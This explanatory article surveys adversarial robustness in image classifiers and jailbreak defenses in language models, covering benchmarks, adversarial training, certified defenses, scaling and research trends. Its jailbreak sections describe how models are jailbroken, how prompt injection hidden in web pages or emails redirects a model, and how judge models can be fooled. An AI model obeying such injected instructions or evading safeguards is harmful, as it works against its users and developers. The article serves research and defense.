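# Adversarial robustness and jailbreak defense compared with the growth of AI capability

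## What are adversarial examples and jailbreaks, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and the research later spread to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Image classifiers typically fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets them wrong. Language models typically fail on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help its developer has tried to make it refuse. Both kinds of model have become far more capable since 2013, but that does not by itself mean their resistance to attack has kept up. Measuring that resistance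 takes some care, because a robustness figure means little without a statement of what the attacker was allowed to do.

### Adversarial examples

Spammers were disguising words to get past filters well before adversarial images became a concern. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned this evasion into an optimization problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online in 2017. Their classifiers compute a score for each file, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the score fastest (found from the gradient), staying within a set distance of the original. The method worked on handwritten digits and on malware hidden in PDF files. With PDFs, the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so even in this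 early work the permitted changes depended on the application.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Neural networks pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic, with numerical weights that training adjusts. For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong. Random noise was much less effective than deliberate changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images. The definition has hardly changed since then. *Most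 Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network recognizes only one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only arithmetic to explain why changes too small to see can matter so much. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest difference a file can record is 1/255 of the full range. Suppose an attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight of those steps, a limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

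Now take the simplest possible classifier, a linear one. It multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is above or below zero. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the total the same way, by 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. Over all the inputs this comes to

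$$\varepsilon m n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96,$$

where ε is the limit, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. If the attacker instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical movement is

$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{n} = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017.$$

The ratio between the two is √3072, about 55, and it grows with the size of the image. If the classifier's score for an image is on the correct side of zero by 0.5, the aligned change easily flips the result. A change set by coin tosses would have to land nearly 29 standard deviations from its average to do the same. So a classifier can look stable under random testing while an attacker fools it every time.

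Real linear classifiers behave this way. Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked one that told handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much looser limit, a quarter of the pixel range, though people can still read such digits. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then moves every pixel in its own direction by the same amount. It also works on deep networks, but these are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them to be more non-linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The worked example therefore proves that many tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't establish why deep networks in particular are vulnerable.

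### Average case, worst case and robust accuracy

The usual score for a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. This measures average-case performance. Worst-case performance is how well the classifier does when an attacker searches for the most damaging input available. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect, but the rarity of the failure doesn't protect the system from an attacker who can steer towards it.

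Robust accuracy is the worst-case counterpart of clean accuracy. For n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier f,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over every permitted alteration δ, so a single successful alteration makes the image count as an error. The expression under the maximum limits the size of δ. Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ (the "infinity norm") is the largest change to any single value, and all images within ε of the original make up a "norm ball" around it. With ε = 8/255, this is the rule from the worked example.

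Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack might have broken more images, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues try to limit this by running every model on their public leaderboard through AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that survived the previous ones. "Certified" methods prove a lower bound, but it often falls well below the real robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on the leaderboard's records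 for 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, each with a clean and a robust accuracy. Both numbers are needed because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless.

The same inner maximum turns up in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

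Here θ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the images, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted alterations, and L for the loss, a penalty that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the defense, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst alteration. In practice the attacker uses projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point in the ball, takes small steps that raise the loss, and after each step moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Each round of adversarial training attacks the current model this way and then trains it on the attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024)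 puts each round at nine times the usual computation with a common ten-step attack.

The 8/255 limit is a convention (for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is 4/255). Researchers chose these limits so that changes within them should not alter an image's correct label, and this mostly holds. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer fit their original label after AutoAttack has altered them, so a perfect score at this limit may not be meaningful. A more basic objection is that few real attackers would limit themselves to small pixel changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules on security grounds to give at least one realistic case where those rules would apply. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change rule is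 highly limited, but defend it as a minimum because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. That seems right, but success under the rule is still fairly weak evidence that a model would withstand such an attacker.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final answer. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), researchers have used the same words for different conditions, so the terms need checking in each paper.

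The attacker's access to the model makes a large difference to measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. A white-box attack at 8/255 cut this to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. When they built the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and tested the resulting images on the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. When they built it on a version with ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%.

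An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues think tests without such attacks have very little value, because existing attacks were designed only for existing defenses. Some defenses, for instance, just scramble the gradients that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but the adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who searches another way will find them. Cryptographers have also long assumed that the attacker knows the design and that only the key is secret (Kerckhoffs' principle).

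Researchers in this tradition also tend to give the attacker plenty of computing power. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defense hasn't increased robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. A company guarding a live service might reasonably care how much time and computing power an attack takes, so two evaluators can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a defense "works".

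### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, gives a formal definition that resembles the one for images. An attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into another prompt. A judge, either a person or a program, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model's response fulfills the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may look nothing like it. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

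In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The outsider may want to extract private data or delete files. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which the user is working against the developer.

Developers have two main kinds of defense against jailbreaks. Refusal training adjusts the language model itself, using examples of harmful requests, often including known jailbreaks, and the refusals it should give. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's refusal training. Either defense can also block harmless requests, which are called false refusals. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are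 Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a model that refuses everything is trivially safe. The false-refusal rate therefore partly measures whether a defended chatbot is still useful, as clean accuracy does for image classifiers, although no fixed test covers everything people want from a chatbot.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to define than a misclassified image

An adversarial image must stay close to an original image, within the distance set by the norm ball, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreaks have no similar starting point or distance limit, because the developer wants the model never to produce certain content, whatever the input. An attacker may write a story, hold a long conversation or append gibberish, and in some studies may even retrain the model. Still, asking a model to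 repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied should not count as a jailbreak, because it reveals no meaningful weakness.

The missing limit also weakens the measurement. Against image classifiers, simple programs that follow gradients find more damaging inputs than any person could. Text is made of discrete words, which gives these programs no smooth path to follow. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that expert humans routinely outdid automated attacks on language models. A good test result for a chatbot is therefore a looser upper bound on its robustness than the same result for a classifier.

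A program can count an image classifier's errors because every test image has a correct label. Harm is harder to measure because it has no formal definition, so researchers have relied on proxies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes how early studies counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was useless to the attacker. Classifiers built to detect toxic language miss harmful instructions in neutral prose. More recent studies mostly ask another language model to judge. In a test on 100 prompts and responses in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts reached 95% agreement, and the best automated judge, GPT-4, which is now an old model, reached 88%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges get worse on the unusual text that jailbreaks produce, and cites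 work in which attacks on the judges could make them pass every harmful output as safe.

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of a successful attack. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions. The most lenient counts any failure to refuse as a success, even if the answer is wrong. The strictest requires the answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. The same set of responses will give a high attack success rate under the first definition and possibly a very low one under the second.

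Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates when they shouldn't. The quantity a rate estimates depends on the criterion for success, the mix of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. If two studies differ on these, comparing their rates is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The number of attempts alone can outweigh all the other differences. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries at a given request. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, so one study could truthfully report a success rate of 5% and another 99% for the same attack on the same model.

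## How much did robust accuracy rise on image benchmarks?

On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2018 to about 74% in 2024. The best classifier still gets about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack, while ordinary classifiers get almost all of them right without an attack. Every record-setting model in that period used adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

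Before the network learns from a batch of images, the training program attacks them by projected gradient descent. Each step updates the alteration δ by

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big).$$

For each pixel value, the sign function keeps only the direction of change that raises the loss. α is the step size, and the projection enforces the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 each.

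If a pixel value is 100 in the original image, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the limit lets it range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and raising it increases the loss, the first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the program sets it to 108. Later steps may lower it, because the best direction for one value depends on the other 3,071, which are also changing. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16.

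The network then trains on the altered image with its original label, and the next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, which penalizes the network both for misclassifying the clean image and for changing its output under attack. A number β sets how much the second penalty counts.

### What RobustBench and AutoAttack standardize

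Scores from different papers are hard to compare if each research group chooses its own attack. The RobustBench leaderboard fixes the test images, the limit on how much each image can be changed, and the attack. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores.

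A fixed attack gives a reliable result only for some kinds of model, so the maintainers of RobustBench exclude models that make random choices or run an optimization loop while classifying an image. DiffPure, for example, is a defense that adds random noise to an image and then cleans it with an image generator. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 classifier with this defense keeps 71.03% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 46.84% under an attack that averages over the defense's randomness.

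Croce and colleagues, who maintain the leaderboard, want to keep the defenses they accept from overfitting to AutoAttack, so they invite adaptive attacks from outside, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high. The leaderboard ranks models by "best-known" robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, and this has changed the order at the top. MeanSparse, a filtering step added to an already trained network, appeared to raise the record holder's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, a better attack brought it down to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse.

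### The CIFAR-10 record

The table lists successive records by the leaderboard's dates, which are often those of a conference rather than the first draft. For example, the paper by Mądry and colleagues came out in 2017 but appears under 2018.

| Date on the leaderboard | Clean accuracy | Best-known robust accuracy | Training images added to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
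| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | outside photographs |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | outside photographs |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | outside photographs |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

The 2024 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. Robust accuracy had risen by roughly 30 points since 2018, with 22 of those points gained by October 2020 and the other 8 over nearly four more years. The slowdown looks a little milder when measured as a proportional drop in errors. The share of images that the best model got wrong under attack fell by about two fifths in the first period, from 56% to 34%, and by just under a quarter in the second, to 26%.

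Extra photographs contributed a good deal to the early records, though. The group that set the October 2020 record also trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 alone, and that model reached 57.14%, nearly nine points less. Synthetic images don't count as outside data on the leaderboard, so the 2024 model competes in the category without outside photographs. The best score in that category rose by 13 points up to October 2020 and by almost 17 afterwards. Although most of the overall gain came by 2020, the methods still improved considerably after that.

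Much of the later improvement came from training on synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network trained repeatedly on the same images learns to resist attacks on them without becoming equally robust on new ones. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tested one network with a forty-step attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. The network kept 56.85% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 alone and 73.77% when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 77% to 94%.

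### Where the best model's errors come from

Robust accuracy reflects two kinds of error. Of every 100 test images, the 2024 record holder misclassifies about 6 without an attack. AutoAttack finds a successful alteration for about 20 more, leaving 74 correctly classified. The 2018 network misclassifies 13 without an attack and another 43 under attack, leaving 44. The attack's success rate on images that the best model initially classified correctly therefore fell from about half to about a fifth. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard misclassifies only 5 images in 100 without an attack, but the attack succeeds on all of the other 95.

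Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy at a 2025 conference. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and their model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. The 3.9-point improvement they report is over the 2023 record, and their result is 1.3 points above the 2024 record. Per hundred images, their model makes about two fewer errors than the 2024 record holder when there is no attack, but the attack adds about 21 errors, compared with 20 for the record holder. If the result holds up, the gain since 2024 came from better ordinary classification and not from greater resistance to the attack.

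### Harder image collections

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench is 42.66%, up from 36.88% in October 2020. The leading model dates from 2023. Wu and colleagues report 44.07%, again from their own test.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the top model in the leaderboard records that *VanillaBench* uses has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The model uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack. Better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse models by two to three points on both CIFAR collections, so the true ImageNet figure may well be lower. The perturbation limit of 4/255 is also half the limit for CIFAR-10, so the 62% on ImageNet and the 74% on CIFAR-10 aren't directly comparable.

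The leaderboard also leaves out some work. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a network with one billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on one billion images. None of the 30 ImageNet models in the *VanillaBench* records comes close.

### What certified defenses guarantee

Every robust accuracy figure given so far could fall if someone finds a better attack. A certified defense can instead prove that no alteration of a particular image within the limit will change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds.

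One way to get such a proof is to follow ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The pixel value of 100 becomes the range from 92 to 108, and the program computes the lowest and highest values that each later calculation could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted alteration can succeed. The ranges tend to be too wide because the program lets each number take its worst value independently, even when no single image could produce all those values together. The proof can therefore fail for an image that is safe.

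Training can keep the ranges narrow, but it lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench includes one small network, from 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so on only 40 of the 10,000 test images does it withstand the attack without a proof that it is robust. But its clean accuracy is just 44.73%, less than half that of the current record holder. According to the RobustBench home page, the leaderboard's maintainers focus on defenses tested by attack and refer readers elsewhere for certified ones, so 32% isn't necessarily the current record for certified accuracy.

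Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network picks the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies (with p above one half), then the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

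Here a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and p = 90%, R is about 0.32. The program can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Smoothing suits limits on total length much better than limits on each pixel, such as the 8/255 rule. An alteration that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. To certify against it with σ = 0.25, the network would have to give the same label to all but about two noisy copies in a trillion, which no realistic sample could establish. With σ = 1, only 96% of the copies would need the same label, but noise that strong obscures the picture. Either kind of certificate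 covers only the alterations in its threat model, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

### How much clean accuracy robust models give up

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how well an ordinary classifier does on the same images. *VanillaBench* supplies that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's tables. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%, so the robust models make nearly thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images. In clean accuracy, the ten most robust models are about 13 points behind the best ordinary classifier on ImageNet and 21 points behind on CIFAR-100.

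Part of the difference arises because robustness researchers often use older architectures, not because of adversarial training. Across all 30 ImageNet models, the average gap is 17.9 points to the best ordinary classifier and 8.5 points to an ordinary network with a matching architecture. For CIFAR-10, the gaps are 12.0 and 7.6 points. About half of the architecture comparisons across the four tables use a similar network because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact one. Limiting the CIFAR-10 comparison to exact matches raises the average gap from 7.6 to 7.9 points.

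The better models lose less clean accuracy. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust network of the same type has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy. Whether that robustness is worth losing 2.6 points of clean accuracy depends on how likely an attack is. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably keep the ordinary network, while one that screens uploads for forbidden images might not.

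Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together, as the table of records shows. Developers can still trade one for the other by adjusting the training, but in good models, giving up clean accuracy now gains little robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β in TRADES from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

### What more computing power would buy

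If larger networks and more images raised robust accuracy before 2024, still larger ones might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven different generator settings. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their main formula is

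$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where L is the loss (with both clean and attacked images counted), N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results, and α and β here have nothing to do with the step size or the TRADES setting. The two fractions shrink as the network and the collection of images grow, but E stays. Worse synthetic images raise E, so no quantity of them can fully make up for poor quality.

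The formulas worked well within the range that could be tested. They suggested that the network that set the record before last, in 2023, was too large, at 267 million parameters, for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. The same approach with more computation produced the 73.71% record.

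Beyond that range, the researchers predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their record model used a little over 10²¹, so computation would have to double about thirty times. By their estimate, this would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The extrapolation is shaky because it spans nine orders of magnitude and rests on a single family of architectures and a single image collection. But even if it is off by a factor of a thousand, making the present method bigger would not be enough to solve the problem.

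Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in *Scaling compute is not all you need for adversarial robustness* (2023), but their study was smaller, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that its formulas leave out the quality of the training images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2% fall in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4% fall. The models also differed in how their developers trained them and chose their images, and some trained on smaller, carefully selected collections were more robust than others trained on far more data.

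### How much of the remaining gap is real

The predicted ceiling near 90% made Bartoldson and colleagues suspect a problem with the test. Three members of their team looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that the record model got wrong, and recognized about 64% of them on average. If people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

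The team added answers from GPT-4 to decide which images the attack had ruined. They kept an image as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images no longer fit their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the 727 images, the record model scores 79.49% and the average person scores 96.46%.

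A little over a quarter of the record model's errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. The remaining errors, on 19 of every hundred images, are mostly ones a person would avoid. The exact numbers are uncertain because they rely on only three raters, all from the research team. The comparison also favors people, because the attack targeted the network's weaknesses and not theirs.

Robust accuracy rose by 30 points in six years, and the score could never have reached 100%, so "plateau" is a doubtful description of the whole record. Gains did become smaller after 2020, and they required much more compute. The trend since 2024 is harder to judge because the leaderboard seems to have become inactive. Of the 98 robust models in its main CIFAR-10 table, 25 are dated 2020, 23 are dated 2021, 17 are dated 2022, 4 are dated 2023 and 10 are dated 2024, with none newer. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms,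 a site that tracks open-source software, recorded that the leaderboard's code had last changed in March of that year. A record that stands for two years is weaker evidence that progress has stalled if few people are submitting models to beat it, and the strong result from Wu and colleagues was never added to the leaderboard.

Other researchers are still working on the same benchmark. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from having the classifier learn from an image generator's internal representations as well as from the pictures it generates. Adversarial training takes less compute with a weaker attack that uses fewer steps, but the network sometimes loses almost all its robustness partway through. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a safeguard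 against this failure. With it, a small network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of its four training runs collapsed. That is 23 points below the record but above the best result from 2018, which came from a much larger network.

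## How much research went into robustness, and what did it yield?

Adversarial robustness is one of the most heavily studied topics in AI safety, so neglect by safety researchers doesn't explain why it has improved slowly. The research produced a lasting training method, much better testing standards, and many small variations on known attacks. Many of the thousands of papers on the problem weren't trying to make anything more robust, so slow progress despite so much research doesn't show that the problem is intractable.

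### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote several of the papers already mentioned, spent years keeping a list of papers on adversarial examples from arXiv, a site where researchers often post work before a conference or journal accepts it. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the total at over 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university now continues the list and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

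The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because Waseda University uses a classifier to choose the papers. The classifier learned from Carlini's list which words tend to mark a paper that belongs there, and it gives each new paper a score. On papers held back from its training, it would rank a randomly chosen listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. But the page shows every paper that scores 40% or more, so it includes some that, by their scores, are more likely not to belong. One entry from August 2026, which scored 73%, is about detecting SQL injection, an ordinary attack on website databases. Others deal with poisoned training data or prompt injection.

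Carlini's list averaged about 180 papers a month between late 2019 and September 2025, and the continuation has averaged about 245. The change of method may account for some of the increase, but interest in the subject hasn't collapsed.

### Comparison with other safety research

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers into clusters by citation and then looked for clusters about safety. They found 6,154 papers in clusters on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and 4,039 on reward learning (having a system learn what its goal should be). The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

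Together, these clusters made up less than 1% of AI research, and the robustness clusters made up about 0.3%. Robustness therefore had many papers for a safety topic but very few compared with AI research as a whole, which may partly explain why capability grew faster.

A 2026 post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model sorted them by title and abstract and labeled 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 298 were about adversarial robustness, 286 about red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) and 199 about safeguards. Together, the three groups make up a third of the safety papers, more than the 657 on interpretability. Adversarial robustness alone was the largest safety area from 2020 until interpretability overtook it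 in 2023.

This count probably leaves out most of the work on images. It includes only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021, while *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defenses from roughly the same period, at six leading vision and machine-learning venues.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, uses a much broader definition of safety. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it estimated that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, but it gave no separate figure for robustness.

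None of these counts measures money or staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does record the funders named in papers' acknowledgments. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears in 120 safety papers and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, but acknowledgments don't show grant sizes, and these totals cover all safety research. Paper counts are a rough substitute for data on money and staff, since a paper making a minor change to a known attack counts as much as one that took a year of work on a large computing cluster.

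### What the papers produced

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it in 2017, still underlies the best results on the main image benchmark. Researchers also learned to test defenses properly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few principles, such as averaging over a defense's random choices when computing the gradient, were enough to break most early defenses and make evaluations much more reliable. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench then gave researchers a common test.

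A large share of the papers were not about defense. In the 2021 survey, defense was the subject of around 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues but only 40% at computer-vision venues. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 review papers on AI security and found that 11 cited more attack papers than defense papers. Reviews that cited more defense papers usually did so because they covered one particular defensive method. Citations in reviews are an imperfect measure of what researchers publish, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, tools for evading facial recognition are counted as attacks, although their users might call them defenses.

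The complaint about small variations is strongest for jailbreaks. A 2025 post in ICLR Blogposts, which accompanies the conference, calls jailbreak research "a new sort of ImageNet competition", in which researchers compete for slightly higher scores. The typical paper it criticizes exploits a known weakness in models 5% more often. The post also notes that researchers still test defenses with the original GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model comply, rather than with its slightly better successors. The improvements probably weren't worth much if other researchers don't use them.

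The post argues that conferences should accept jailbreak papers that break a defense with a serious claim to robustness or that study new kinds of system. It also gives the objections that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, and that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. The author largely accepts the second objection but would still prefer newcomers to start on more promising problems.

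Work on less popular kinds of data is scattered as well as repetitive. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found 53 papers on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as financial records, spread over 46 venues. Research groups can therefore easily miss each other's work.

### The argument that the field isn't progressing

The harshest assessment comes from Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who have spent years in the field. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper appeared at ICML and is a later version of a 2025 preprint with a milder title. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

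The lack of a distance limit makes jailbreaks hard to define and also makes defenses harder to build. With a limit on pixel changes, defenders can train against an exactly defined set of attacks and sometimes prove that a model resists them. Defenders of language models train on known attacks, add filters or randomly alter the input. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these methods produces a system whose security anyone can analyze formally.

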